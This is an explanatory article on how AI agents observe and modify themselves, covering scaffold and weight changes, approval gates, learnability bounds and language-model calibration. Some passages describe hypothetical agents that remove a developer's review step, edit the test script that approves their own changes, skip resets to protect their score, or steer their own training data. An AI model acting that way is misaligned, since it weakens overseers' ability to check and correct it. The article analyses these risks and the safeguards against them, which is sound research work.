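# Self-reflection and self-modification in AI systems, how they differ from learning, and the safety problems they raise

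## What an AI system can observe and change about itself while running

An AI system engages in self-reflection when it uses information about its own reasoning or performance, such as an estimate that an answer is probably wrong. It engages in self-modification when it chooses to change the parts of itself that govern its later behaviour or learning. Both ideas predate language models. Programs that alter their own instructions as they run have a long history in computer science, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and the technique is still used in just-in-time compilation, which makes software run faster.

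Many AI systems now run as agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and checking results. Some agents keep notes for later use, and some experimental ones rewrite their own code or retrain the model they run on. These changes complicate safety testing, because test results describe a system as it was when tested. But ordinary learning also changes a system, so it is not clear that self-modification brings new kinds of danger. That depends largely on which part changes, how long the change lasts, and who or what approves it.

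### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and generates more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary for developers, a model alone has no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops.

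The scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, consists of the prompts, tools and program code around the model that supply what it lacks. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four necessary elements: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control, such as a limit or an automatic check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. Without that control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports. Some authors use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the code that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two overlap in practice because the running code keeps reassembling the prompts and tool lists, so one word can serve for both.

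During a task, the model can read its context: instructions, file contents, command output and its own earlier reasoning. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the context as the agent's working memory and distinguishes it from a long-term store, which holds facts and records of past episodes. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a long-term store made up of instruction files written by users and notes the agent writes from the corrections it receives. Both load at the start of every conversation. Anthropic warns that the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. They can influence what the agent does, but a user who wants to block an action outright has to install separate code.

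Two further parts, the update rule and the approval gate, are easy to overlook because they often sit outside the agent's own program. The update rule is the procedure that turns experience into a changed system, whether by adjusting weights or by writing a note. The approval gate is the test or authority that decides whether a proposed change stays. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses experience to change only the scaffold code, while the model and tools stay fixed. The method divides the available tasks into a training set that supplies experience, a gate set that determines which new versions of the code are accepted, and a final set that is withheld from the optimiser and used to report results. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) treats the source of feedback, its form and the criterion for keeping a change as three separate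 matters, so a system may revise itself based on its own critique while an outside score determines whether the revision is kept.

In most products, the weights, the scaffold's code, the update rule and the gate stay fixed during use. The context changes constantly, and so does memory if the product has it. *Agentic Large Language Models* observes that even in systems that improve their own prompts, people usually write the outer improvement code, and it does not change as the agent learns.

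### Object level and meta level

The vocabulary for self-observation comes from psychology. Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking or learning, and the psychologist John Flavell presented it in 1979 as a new area of research. AI researchers most often borrow the model in Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which splits cognition into an object level and a meta level. When a student prepares for an exam, memorising the material happens at the object level. The student judges how well they have learned each item, and decides when to move on, at the meta level. Only the meta level contains a model of the other.

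Two flows of information connect the levels. In monitoring, the meta level receives information from the object level, and in control, it acts on the object level. Nelson and Narens compare these to listening and speaking through a telephone handset. Control yields no information by itself, so it needs monitoring to be useful. Monitoring can exist without control, as in the "spylike" mechanism Nelson and Narens describe, which has information about a system but no power over it.

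They also say that control can change either the state of the object-level process or the process itself. For AI systems, this is roughly the difference between switching tactics in the middle of a task and self-modification.

People make errors in monitoring, and these lead to errors in control. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of perfect recall, but they then recalled only 49 percent. Poor monitoring can still be useful. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) cites a system that turns word problems into equations. Fewer than half of the errors it flagged were real (a precision of 0.488), but overall accuracy reached 0.877 because the system passed flagged cases to a stronger model for correction. Shakarian finds very little AI research on control in the fuller psychological sense of deciding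 how much effort a task deserves. Whether a language model's reports about itself reflect its internal states at all is a separate empirical question.

### Six steps of self-revision

The ways an agent can revise itself fall into a rough order, from making a passing observation to changing the standard it uses to accept further changes.

| Step | What changes | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? | Can a person undo it? |
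|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observing only | Nothing, apart from an estimate in the context | Until the task ends | Yes, if the agent writes it out | There is nothing to undo |
| 2. Changing strategy within a task | The plan in the context | Until the task ends | Mostly, in the task log | Yes, by interrupting; edits to files remain |
| 3. Writing to memory or tools | Notes, stored episodes, saved scripts | Until someone or something deletes them | Yes, as text or code | Yes, entry by entry |
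| 4. Editing the scaffold | Prompts, control flow, tool code | Until the next edit | Yes, though the volume may be large | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |
| 5. Changing the weights | The numbers inside the model | Until further training or a rollback | No | Only wholesale, from a saved copy |
| 6. Changing the approval gate | The test or authority that admits changes | Until someone restores it; changes it admitted persist | Usually, if the gate is code | The gate, yes; the changes it admitted need testing again |

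In a hypothetical example, a developer asks a coding agent to repair a payments library with four failing tests. The agent edits the function that rounds amounts, then writes in its reasoning that the repair is probably incomplete because it hasn't opened the code that handles currencies. If it submits the repair anyway, it has only observed (step 1), without changing what it did.

Suppose instead that the agent runs the tests, finds three still failing, drops the rounding theory and searches the project's history for the edit that broke them. This is a routine change of strategy (step 2). Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a bug fix as a repeated cycle in which the agent adjusts to what it learns from each step and the user can interrupt at any point. The new plan disappears when the session closes. The repaired code remains, but that is a change to the library rather than to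 the agent. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, likewise counts a saved piece of work as a lasting improvement of the agent only if it also changes something that the agent reuses.

The cause is a time-zone setting. The agent saves a note about it and a short script that applies the right setting before each test run (step 3). The next week, a new session with none of the old context loads the note and finishes an hour sooner. The developer can open the file and delete the note. If the note had read "time-zone failures in this project can be ignored", the new session would still have loaded it, and deleting it would not retract any faulty code the agent had already passed.

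At step 4 the agent edits its own program. It raises the number of retries, rewrites its standing instructions and removes a pause in which the developer reviewed each edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest research system, which was built at Meta. That system starts with a command line, a file editor and an instruction to modify any part of its own codebase. It may rewrite its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and control flow, including the code that proposes the next rewrite. Over successive versions it added a performance tracker and a memory file without being told to. The researchers logged every code change, so the changes can in principle be inspected, although a long run produces a lot of them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists precautions that such systems need, including regression tests, isolated versions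 and the ability to roll back.

In step 5, the agent changes the model itself by gathering its own successful repairs and starting a training run on them, which produces new weights. Nobody can read the difference between the old and new weights as a list of lessons. The developer can restore a saved copy, but that discards the good lessons with the bad. Researchers have the same problem when they try to measure what a system has learned. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes withholding acquired knowledge from a system as straightforward when the knowledge is in a memory snapshot, code or prompts, but as requiring a special experimental design when it is in weights.

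Up to this point the developer's company has kept a changed agent only if it passes 200 fixed repair tasks. At step 6 the agent edits the script that runs them and drops 20 tasks as unreliable. The edit may be sensible, and it is only a few lines long, far easier to read than a change of weights. It ranks as the deepest step because every later change is judged by the new standard, and restoring the old script does not remove changes already accepted. Zhang and colleagues prevented their system from changing most of this layer, partly for safety and partly to stop it from gaming its evaluation. The evaluator, the task data, the underlying model and, in the main experiments, the rule that selects which versions produce successors were all fixed. In a side experiment they let the system rewrite the selection rule. Starting from random choice, it developed more structured rules and reached an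 average test score of 0.491, against 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for a rule that people had designed, though with five runs each the differences were not statistically significant. The evaluator was still fixed, so the experiment covers only part of step 6.

### A compact notation

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give a short formal description of agents that change through use. An agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, depends on a set of components

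θ = (M, mem, T, W),

where M is the model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow, meaning the way the scaffold organises the work. During a task the agent produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish, and then receives feedback r, either from the environment or from its own critique. An evolution function f turns all this into the next version of the agent:

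θ′ = f(θ, τ, r).

The function may change one or more components, and it runs again after each task. In the payments example, steps 1 and 2 add to τ and leave θ unchanged. Step 3 changes mem and T, step 4 changes W and often T, and step 5 changes M. Ordinary learning fits the same equation, so the notation alone does not distinguish learning from self-modification.

Step 6 falls outside θ because the approval gate is part of f. A second notation, from Liu and colleagues, covers it. They use the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. The improver has its own version number and can itself be a target of improvement. The approval gate is the part of the improver that evaluates and selects changes.

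Shao and colleagues add that the designer of such an agent looks for the f that maximises total utility over a series of tasks, where utility is typically a measure of performance. Safety affects that total only if someone includes it in the utility measure. If the feedback doesn't cover deleted files, an agent that becomes faster at repairs but less careful about deleting files will be scored as improved.

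### Who decides what and how to learn

The six steps don't specify who controls the process. Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition extrinsic when a loop designed by people determines what the agent learns, how it learns and how to judge its progress, and intrinsic when the agent determines these things itself. They concede that people program every agent, but their distinction depends on who is in control during learning.

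STaR, a method from 2022, lies near the extrinsic end. A model attempts problems, and the method trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The weights change, as in step 5, but the model does not choose its problems, assess its abilities or adjust the procedure. If self-modification means a change that the system itself chooses, STaR involves hardly any, even though it changes the system deeply. Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, makes more of the choices itself. It keeps track of what it can do, proposes its next goals and stores new skills as small programs, so its weights never change. People designed the procedure it uses to acquire skills, and that procedure stays fixed. Because STaR's deep change is extrinsic while Voyager's shallower one is largely intrinsic, a safety assessment has to consider depth and control separately.

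Liu and van der Schaar favour more intrinsic control. They argue that fixed loops fail when the tasks change and become inadequate as the agent grows more capable, for instance when it gets better at solving problems than at checking its solutions. Their case studies suggest that agents with more control over their learning make more sustained progress, but they call this a hypothesis that still needs systematic study. They do not recommend full autonomy, under which an agent might repeat itself without making progress or drift away from human values. In one compromise they sketch, people set the goals and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. In the payments example, the developer could let the agent write notes and edit its scaffold freely, but keep the 200 test tasks where the agent cannot edit them.

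## How self-modification differs from ordinary learning

The equation θ′ = f(θ, τ, r) describes both a spam filter that retrains every night and an agent that rewrites its own code. They differ in which parts of the learning process, represented by f, the system itself can change.

### Fixed and chosen update rules

In ordinary learning,

w(t+1) = U(w(t), data),

where w is what the system has learned so far, usually its weights, and U is the update rule. For gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, the rule is

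w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)).

The loss L measures how wrong the predictions are, ∇L points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Only the spam filter's weights change every night. Its engineers chose in advance the loss, the step size, the test that a new version must pass, and the model family, which is the set of all functions the network could compute under some setting of its weights.

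In self-modification, the system chooses at least one of these itself. Its state is then the bundle (w, U, H, G), where H is the model family and G the approval gate, and a step can replace any item the system can access. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, makes a similar distinction for both brains and machines. Koch distinguishes the rules that govern behaviour (such as weights), the mechanisms that change those rules (such as an optimiser), and the criteria that select among changes (such as a loss function). *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and simulated agents, uses "recursive" only for updates that reach the improvement process itself, such as its reward code or verifiers.

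Whether a system modifies *itself* also depends on where one draws its boundary. When a company fine-tunes a model, the training code changes the model from outside, so by Koch's definition the model has not modified itself. If the system includes both the model and its training code, the same update counts as self-modification, though only of a shallow kind. Koch warns that widening the boundary this way changes what is being studied and gives the model no new powers. There is a better case for including the training code when the coding agent gathers its own successful repairs and starts a training run on them, because the agent decides when to train and on what data.

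In gradient descent, a formula computes each change, and the engineers who chose the formula can work out what kinds of change it will produce. A self-modifying agent instead proposes particular edits, such as a new retry loop or a different prompt, and the possible edits may be as varied as the programs it can write.

Self-modification also differs from ordinary learning in the criterion for accepting a change. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) distinguish the loss, which measures error on the task, from utility, the score an agent uses to decide whether to modify itself. Utility may include speed, cost or benchmark results. In their model, an agent adopts an edit when it can prove, given its limited evidence, that the edit immediately raises utility. Such an edit can still damage the conditions under which the agent learns from data, a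 conflict they call the utility-learning tension.

Something must stay fixed in both learning and self-modification. Koch points out that any definite judgement of a change relies on a criterion that stays fixed while the judgement is made, even if the next change targets that criterion. In the Meta system described earlier, which could rewrite the code that proposes its own rewrites, the evaluator and the underlying model stayed fixed. That leaves open whether the system's update rule changed or the system only got better at its tasks. Koch proposes testing this with new tasks. A system that has only learned better answers should learn new material much as before, whereas one with a changed update rule should learn all of it differently.

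In one such experiment, Zhang and colleagues took agents that had modified themselves while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When they transferred only the part that proposes changes and ran it for 50 rounds, the best resulting agent's test score rose by 0.620. The gain was 0.100 when they transferred only the task-solving part and 0.630 when they transferred both. Agents that started from scratch gained nothing. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the modified way of proposing changes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that such improvements exist in limited settings, but cautions that running an optimiser repeatedly is not enough to establish one.

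### Keeping count of failed attempts

In ordinary training, the developer's pipeline saves old versions and logs what happened. A self-modifying agent may keep its own records, and gaps in them can invalidate its tests. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless edits, each with a 5 percent chance of passing its test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Someone who sees a record of only the successful test will think the evidence is strong.

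In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in a numerical exercise in which a program adjusted the settings of an integration method over 40 rounds. When the program adopted whatever looked better in a short screening test, and the error tolerance was one in a thousand, 76.5 percent of 2,000 runs kept at least one change that was no improvement. They propose an error budget that covers the system's whole life. If the total allowed chance of a mistake is δ, the k-th attempt is allowed a chance of δ/(k(k+1)), and these chances never add up to more than δ. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025 and the second about 0.008.

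The arithmetic works only if every attempt counts, including failed and interrupted ones, and if restarting the program does not reset the counter. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the counter, the tests and the test data where the agent cannot edit them. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues had already tied self-modification to a history in the 1990s with their success-story algorithm. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm backtracks through a system's changes to its own policy and undoes changes to secure a lasting acceleration of reward.

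Wu and colleagues also show why a new update rule is harder to approve than new weights. To check new weights, one can freeze the model and compare it with the old one on fresh examples. But a poor update rule can produce a good model by luck, so a certificate for one trained model does not extend to the rule that trained it. Checking the rule requires many fresh training runs.

### Five axes of self-modification

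Wang and colleagues divide the system into five parts, or axes, to examine how each kind of change affects the system's ability to learn. They describe a coding agent that could change along all five.

| Axis | What the system changes | In a coding agent | Effect on the functions it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Update rule, step sizes, when to stop | Replacing a single attempt with a loop of writing, testing and repairing | None, unless a setting also alters the model family |
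| Representational | The functions it can express | Adding stored memories or code templates | Widens the range |
| Architectural | Wiring and flow of information | Adding a planner or a verifier | Widens the range if the new wiring can express more |
| Substrate | The computing machinery and its memory | Changing the environment in which code runs | Usually none |
| Metacognitive | The rule that selects and approves edits | Revising which edits are worth trying | Mainly limits which changes take place |

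The approval gate belongs to the metacognitive axis. "Metacognitive" here refers only to choosing among edits, whereas in psychology it also covers, for example, estimating that an answer is wrong.

A substrate change harms learning when it takes away memory. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that must find a cut-off among the whole numbers, where every number from the cut-off upwards is labelled positive. An ordinary computer can learn the cut-off from examples, but a machine with a fixed number of internal states cannot learn it reliably, however many examples it sees. Some samples that call for different cut-offs will leave the machine in the same state.

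Their analysis centers on the policy-reachable family. An agent starts with some model family, and its decision rule allows certain edits, which lead to further families and further edits. The reachable family contains every predictor in every family the agent could arrive at in this way. It is usually larger than the agent's current family and smaller than everything one could imagine the agent becoming, since the decision rule blocks some paths.

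### The learnability theorem

The guarantee at stake is called PAC learnability, for "probably approximately correct". A learner is given m examples and returns a predictor. The family is PAC learnable if, for any margin ε and any tolerated chance of failure δ, there is a number of examples that suffices for

error of the returned predictor ≤ lowest error in the family + ε

to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee is distribution-free when the same number of examples suffices whatever process generates the data.

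Whether a family has this property depends on its capacity. For yes-or-no predictions, the VC dimension (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures capacity as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For example, the family of cut-offs on a line that label everything to their right positive has a VC dimension of 1. It can give one point either label, but with two points it cannot make the left one positive and the right one negative.

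Wang and colleagues prove that, for independent examples from a fixed source, distribution-free learnability survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite K such that

VC(reachable family) ≤ K.

One half of the proof shows that a bound on the VC dimension of the reachable family is enough. If the VC dimension is at most K, then with high probability the error on the m training examples differs from the true error by at most order √(K/m) for every predictor in the family at once. Because this holds for all the predictors together, the sequence of edits that led the agent to its final predictor does not matter. The predictor with the lowest training error will also have a true error close to the best available.

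The other half shows, by a standard argument, that the guarantee fails without a bound. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any m there is a set of 2m points that the reachable family can label in every possible way. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from those points, whose labels were fixed in advance by coin tosses. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest, so its expected error is at least one quarter. Yet some predictor in the family labels every point correctly. Since this holds for any m, no number of examples can guarantee a low error.

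Even if each new family of predictors is safe when checked separately, the whole path may not be. An agent that holds exactly one predictor at each moment always has a family of VC dimension zero. But if it may swap that predictor for any other, the reachable family contains every possible labelling, and the agent can memorise any sample it sees.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's mathematics is classical; what is new is applying it to the reachable family. They also prove that self-modification can drive capacity to infinity if an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit is always available and the agent's utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity. Few designers would add such a bonus, but Wang and colleagues reply that an agent could drift across the boundary without one if nothing forbids edits that add capacity.

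Real computers have finite storage. A computer that stores at most B bits can hold at most 2^B different predictors, and the VC dimension of such a collection cannot exceed B. An agent with fixed storage therefore always satisfies the theorem's condition. But B may be in the trillions, far more than the number of examples, so in practice the size of K relative to m matters more than whether the condition is met.

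### A polynomial that keeps growing

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between changing how a system learns and changing what it can learn with a small example. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, and the learner must label each one positive or negative. It does so by the sign of a polynomial,

w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w_d x^d,

whose coefficients it fits to the data. At each step, the learner may choose a different optimiser from a short list, and it may also raise the degree d by one if this increases its utility.

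Changing the optimiser affects only how the learner searches for good coefficients, while raising the polynomial's degree gives the learner new functions to choose from. A polynomial of degree d can take any values at d + 1 points, so its sign can give those points any labels. It cannot give alternating labels to d + 2 points, because that would take d + 1 changes of sign and the polynomial has at most d roots. The VC dimension is therefore d + 1.

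Suppose there are m = 1,000 training examples. The guaranteed gap between training error and true error is of order √((d+1)/m), leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Degree d | VC dimension | √((d+1)/1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 100 | 0.32 |
| 249 | 250 | 0.50 |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

Each increase in degree appears to help or at least do no harm, because the best fit to the training data can't get worse. Every polynomial of degree 9 is also a polynomial of degree 10 with a zero coefficient. At degree 999, the learner can fit 1,000 distinct inputs perfectly even if the labels are random. The error term is then 1, and since no error rate can exceed 1, the guarantee doesn't rule anything out.

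Capping the degree according to the amount of data prevents this. The term stays at or below 0.1 if the learner goes no higher than degree 9 with 1,000 examples and degree 99 with 10,000. The cap doesn't limit how often the learner can switch optimisers.

### The Two-Gate rule

Engineers usually guard against this kind of overfitting with a validation set, a sample that the learner does not train on. It would quickly show that most polynomials of degree 999 overfit. But an agent that tests hundreds of edits on the same validation set will eventually find some that fit the quirks of that sample. Wang and colleagues therefore require an edit to pass two gates.

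The validation gate accepts a new predictor only if

validation error (new) ≤ validation error (old) − (2ε + τ).

Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε is the largest amount by which validation error is likely to differ from true error. The capacity gate accepts the edit only if the new model family lies within a reference family fixed in advance. The reference family's VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number of training examples.

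The double ε allows for two possible mistakes. The new predictor may be worse than it looks by ε, and the old one may be better than it looks by ε. After subtracting both, an improvement of τ remains:

true error (new) ≤ validation error (new) + ε
≤ validation error (old) − ε − τ
≤ true error (old) − τ.

With high probability, then, every accepted edit lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the validation set for any number of edits because the bound ε holds for all predictors in the reference family at once. This guarantee requires that the family and the thresholds be fixed before anyone looks at the validation results. It also requires that the agent be unable to loosen the gate, and ensuring this is a problem for oversight.

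The rule is strict. With 10,000 validation examples and a cap of K = 10, ε is of order √(10/10,000), or about 0.03. If τ is 0.01, an edit has to reduce the validation error by about 0.07, so the gate would reject an edit that cut it from 0.20 to 0.15. The constants left out of this estimate could make the requirement stricter. The rule also limits how many edits can ever pass. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30 and the best predictor in the reference family has an error of 0.10, it can make at most 20 improvements of 0.01.

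The error budget of Wu and colleagues avoids the capacity cap but requires fresh test data for each attempt. With a total budget of 0.05, their formula for one simple test shows that about 9,500 paired comparisons are enough to detect a true gain of 0.05 nine times out of ten on the first attempt. By the tenth attempt, this number rises to about 14,700 because less of the budget is available. A developer with plenty of new test cases might prefer this method, while one with a single fixed validation set would find the Two-Gate rule more useful, if the family is small enough to cap. Neither method ensures that the agent will find any improvements.

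### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes independent examples from an unchanging source, but an agent that modifies itself often changes what it encounters. A coding agent that becomes better at short repairs may receive more of them, or may start to attempt tasks it used to refuse, so its old test results no longer reflect the mix of work it does. Wang and colleagues say that such cases need different statistical tools. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes one attempt, a gate that estimates how far an edit shifts the distribution of results, requires a correspondingly larger improvement, and rejects the edit when the evidence is unclear. Wu and colleagues note in a later version of their paper that the safety of that combination remains unproved.

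The analysis also covers one axis at a time, but a real agent may add a memory, a tool and a new approval rule together. Edits that are harmless separately may in combination reach a much larger family. The guarantee then requires a cap on the joint family. Wang and colleagues regard the lack of a practical way to compute this cap as the main open problem.

The most serious limitation is that worst-case bounds predict little about large neural networks. These networks often do well on new examples despite having far more capacity than their training data seem to justify, partly because training tends to find simple solutions and real data have helpful structure. For an agent built on a model with billions of parameters, a bound of this type was probably useless before the agent modified itself, so the agent does not lose a working guarantee by crossing the boundary.

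Wang and colleagues accept that large models can generalise well, but they argue that good behaviour in a fixed model gives no general assurance about a system that keeps enlarging itself on limited evidence. This is a good reason to track growth and to be suspicious of repeated small gains on one benchmark, but not a reason to predict that self-modifying agents will stop learning.

### Is this only continual learning?

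Researchers have long studied systems that keep changing. In online learning, a system updates with each new example. In continual learning, it learns a series of tasks, ideally without forgetting earlier ones. A sceptic could argue that self-modification is just a more dramatic name for the same thing.

This objection becomes precise if we treat the whole bundle (w, U, H, G) as one large w. The procedure that turns today's bundle into tomorrow's is then a fixed update rule, so any self-modifying program becomes an ordinary learner with a bigger state.

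Wang and colleagues concede that self-modification along the algorithmic axis, where a system changes its own update rule, is a form of standard online or continual learning. A system that starts with gradient descent and later switches to another optimiser still follows a single procedure that maps its history to its next update. But they warn that this extra layer of choice lets the system select a rule because it happened to suit a small sample, even if every available rule is sound. For one common kind of training, they show that capping the sum of all step sizes limits the expected gap between training error and true error to an amount proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. The proof requires that replacing one training example would not change the schedule of steps, a condition many adaptive methods would not meet.

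A companion paper by the same three authors, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), answers the objection. It grants that some self-edits fit the formal definition of continual learning, but argues that a safety analysis has to examine more when a system can modify itself. Work on continual learning usually treats the learning mechanism as fixed or governed from outside, whereas self-modification can change the mechanism itself.

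The paper's example concerns neural networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new material, a problem called loss of plasticity. One remedy is to reset some of the network's units periodically. When engineers schedule the resets, this is continual learning. But if an agent can skip the resets, and does so because each one briefly lowers its score, its own choices will reduce its ability to learn and may make it harder to correct later (the paper's term for the ability to be corrected is teachability). Ordinary networks also lose plasticity, but an agent that controls its own resets could choose that loss and make it worse.

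The reply is convincing. Enlarging w, as the sceptic does, produces a fixed update rule, but that rule may be almost useless for predicting what will happen. An engineer who knows the formula for gradient descent, the step size and a limit on the gradient can calculate how far one update could move the weights. For a self-editing agent, the fixed rule might be "run the language model and install whatever code it writes", which permits nearly any successor. On this view, learning and self-modification differ in degree, depending on how much the fixed part rules out.

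Changes to the scaffold fit the older theories least well. Reinforcement learning theory, which describes how an agent learns from rewards, normally treats the agent's possible actions and observations as fixed. Training the weights is consistent with that assumption. But as Ren and colleagues point out, adding a tool or reorganising memory changes those actions and observations, so the agent alters the problem it is solving as well as its solution.

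The same survey traces the distinction through the history of the field. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 improved with experience, but its learning algorithm stayed fixed. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, represented its own problem-solving heuristics as code that it could rewrite and test. It could therefore change its own methods, but its success depended heavily on Lenat, who interpreted the output and did much of the vetting by removing unproductive heuristics by hand.

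### Borderline cases

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Searching for good ones is a routine part of machine learning. Under Wang and colleagues' distinction, tuning the learning rate or the stopping time leaves the model family unchanged, while tuning the number of layers, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on complex solutions) or the amount of retrieved text changes it. Standard validation methods cover both kinds of tuning as long as someone fixes the list of candidates beforehand, but not necessarily when the system can extend the list. An agent that tries five learning rates from a configuration file is doing an ordinary search, but if it edits the file to add larger and larger models, it is in the same position as the growing polynomial.

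Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is harder to classify because the update rule itself is learned. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that discovered a complete rule for reinforcement learning, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The system trained only in toy environments, but the rule it discovered also worked on Atari games. A successor, DiscoRL, matched or surpassed human-designed rules on several sets of games, according to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026).

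This is not self-modification, even though U changes, because the agents that use the rule do not control how it changes. *GREMLIN* (2026), which applies DiscoRL's method to randomly generated environments, is a clear example. A neural network called the teacher takes in an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. To evaluate the teacher, the researchers freeze it and use it to train new agents from scratch. The resulting rule beat an untrained teacher on all 26 test games, though it is unclear whether the approach can produce a competitive rule. An outer procedure written by people shapes the teacher, and the agents then learn under a fixed U. It would become self-modification if an agent could adjust its own teacher while learning from it.

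In-context learning happens when a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. For example, a user might show it ten customer complaints with their categories, and the model then sorts the eleventh correctly without any change to its weights. Ren and colleagues describe the process as a temporary adjustment inside the network, mathematically close to a 1991 design in which one network programs the fast-changing weights of another. In the notation above, the temporary state corresponds to w and the model's fixed computation corresponds to U, so in-context learning is a fast, short-lived form of ordinary learning.

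It comes closer to self-modification once the agent saves the result. Ren and colleagues draw the line here, between a temporary state and a change that the system commits to its lasting configuration. A note about complaint categories is a mild case, because the agent chose what to store but did not change the code that loads its notes. A note with an instruction to ignore a certain kind of correction in future sessions is a stronger case, because it influences how the agent will learn, even though both notes are a line of text in the same file.

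The last case is a model whose outputs become part of its own training data. The update is then

w(t+1) = U(w(t), D(w(t))),

where D(w) is the data that a model with weights w produces. The update rule stays fixed and an external optimiser applies it, so by the formal contrast this is still ordinary learning. Ren and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a kind of self-reference, in which the system improves itself indirectly through the data it generates. They distinguish it from direct editing of prompts, tools or control code.

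Some of the hazards of self-modification appear here without any edit to U. The examples are no longer independent of the learner, which removes an assumption of the learnability theorem. A model may also reinforce its own errors. One common filter keeps only the answers on which several attempts agree, but it fails when the model is confidently wrong, because the attempts agree on the same mistake. Over many rounds, the data can become less varied and the model can deteriorate, which is called model collapse. Adding the generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, can prevent this.

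The model in such a loop influences its training without necessarily choosing the outcome. If it began selecting outputs for their effect on its later weights, it would be choosing how it changes, even though U remained as the engineers wrote it. Checking whether the system can edit its update rule would not detect this, so assessors also need to examine how much control the system has over the data the rule receives.

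## How well language models can observe their own reasoning

An agent that chooses how to change itself needs information about itself, such as which of its answers were wrong and why. Language models readily give such explanations when asked. But their training text contains many descriptions people have written of their own thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing self-description without observing its own reasoning.

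Introspection means reporting an internal state through access that an outside observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels directly but others must infer from that person's face or words. Discussions of introspection in language models often fail to distinguish three abilities that need different tests.

| Ability | Example question for a coding agent | Main test |
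|---|---|---|
| Judging an answer | How likely is this repair to work? | Compare stated confidence with the share of answers that are right |
| Predicting behaviour | Would you ask for help after two failed attempts? | Compare the model's predictions with those of a second model trained on the same behaviour |
| Detecting an internal state | Has anyone altered your internal activity? | Alter the activity, keep the text the same and see whether the report changes |

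Agents rely most on the ability to judge their own answers. This ability does not strictly require introspection, since an outsider could also learn which questions a model tends to get wrong.

### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Calibration is different from ranking, which is good when the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that reports 90 percent confidence in every answer and is right nine times in ten is calibrated, but its confidence levels don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

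Ranking can also survive when calibration fails. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its probability of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The average was 0.617, but it solved only nine, or about 10 percent. The study scored these forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a solved conjecture and 0 for an unsolved one. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Yet it solved three of the nine conjectures it had rated at 0.8 or higher, compared with three of the 61 it had rated below 0.7. A mathematician with time to check only a few proofs would do well to start with the high ratings, but shouldn't believe the numbers.

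How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends on the model and the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.94 between the two for five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and only 0.48 for other models. On a question set graded by difficulty, models were more overconfident on harder questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, though two models did better than the human tester.

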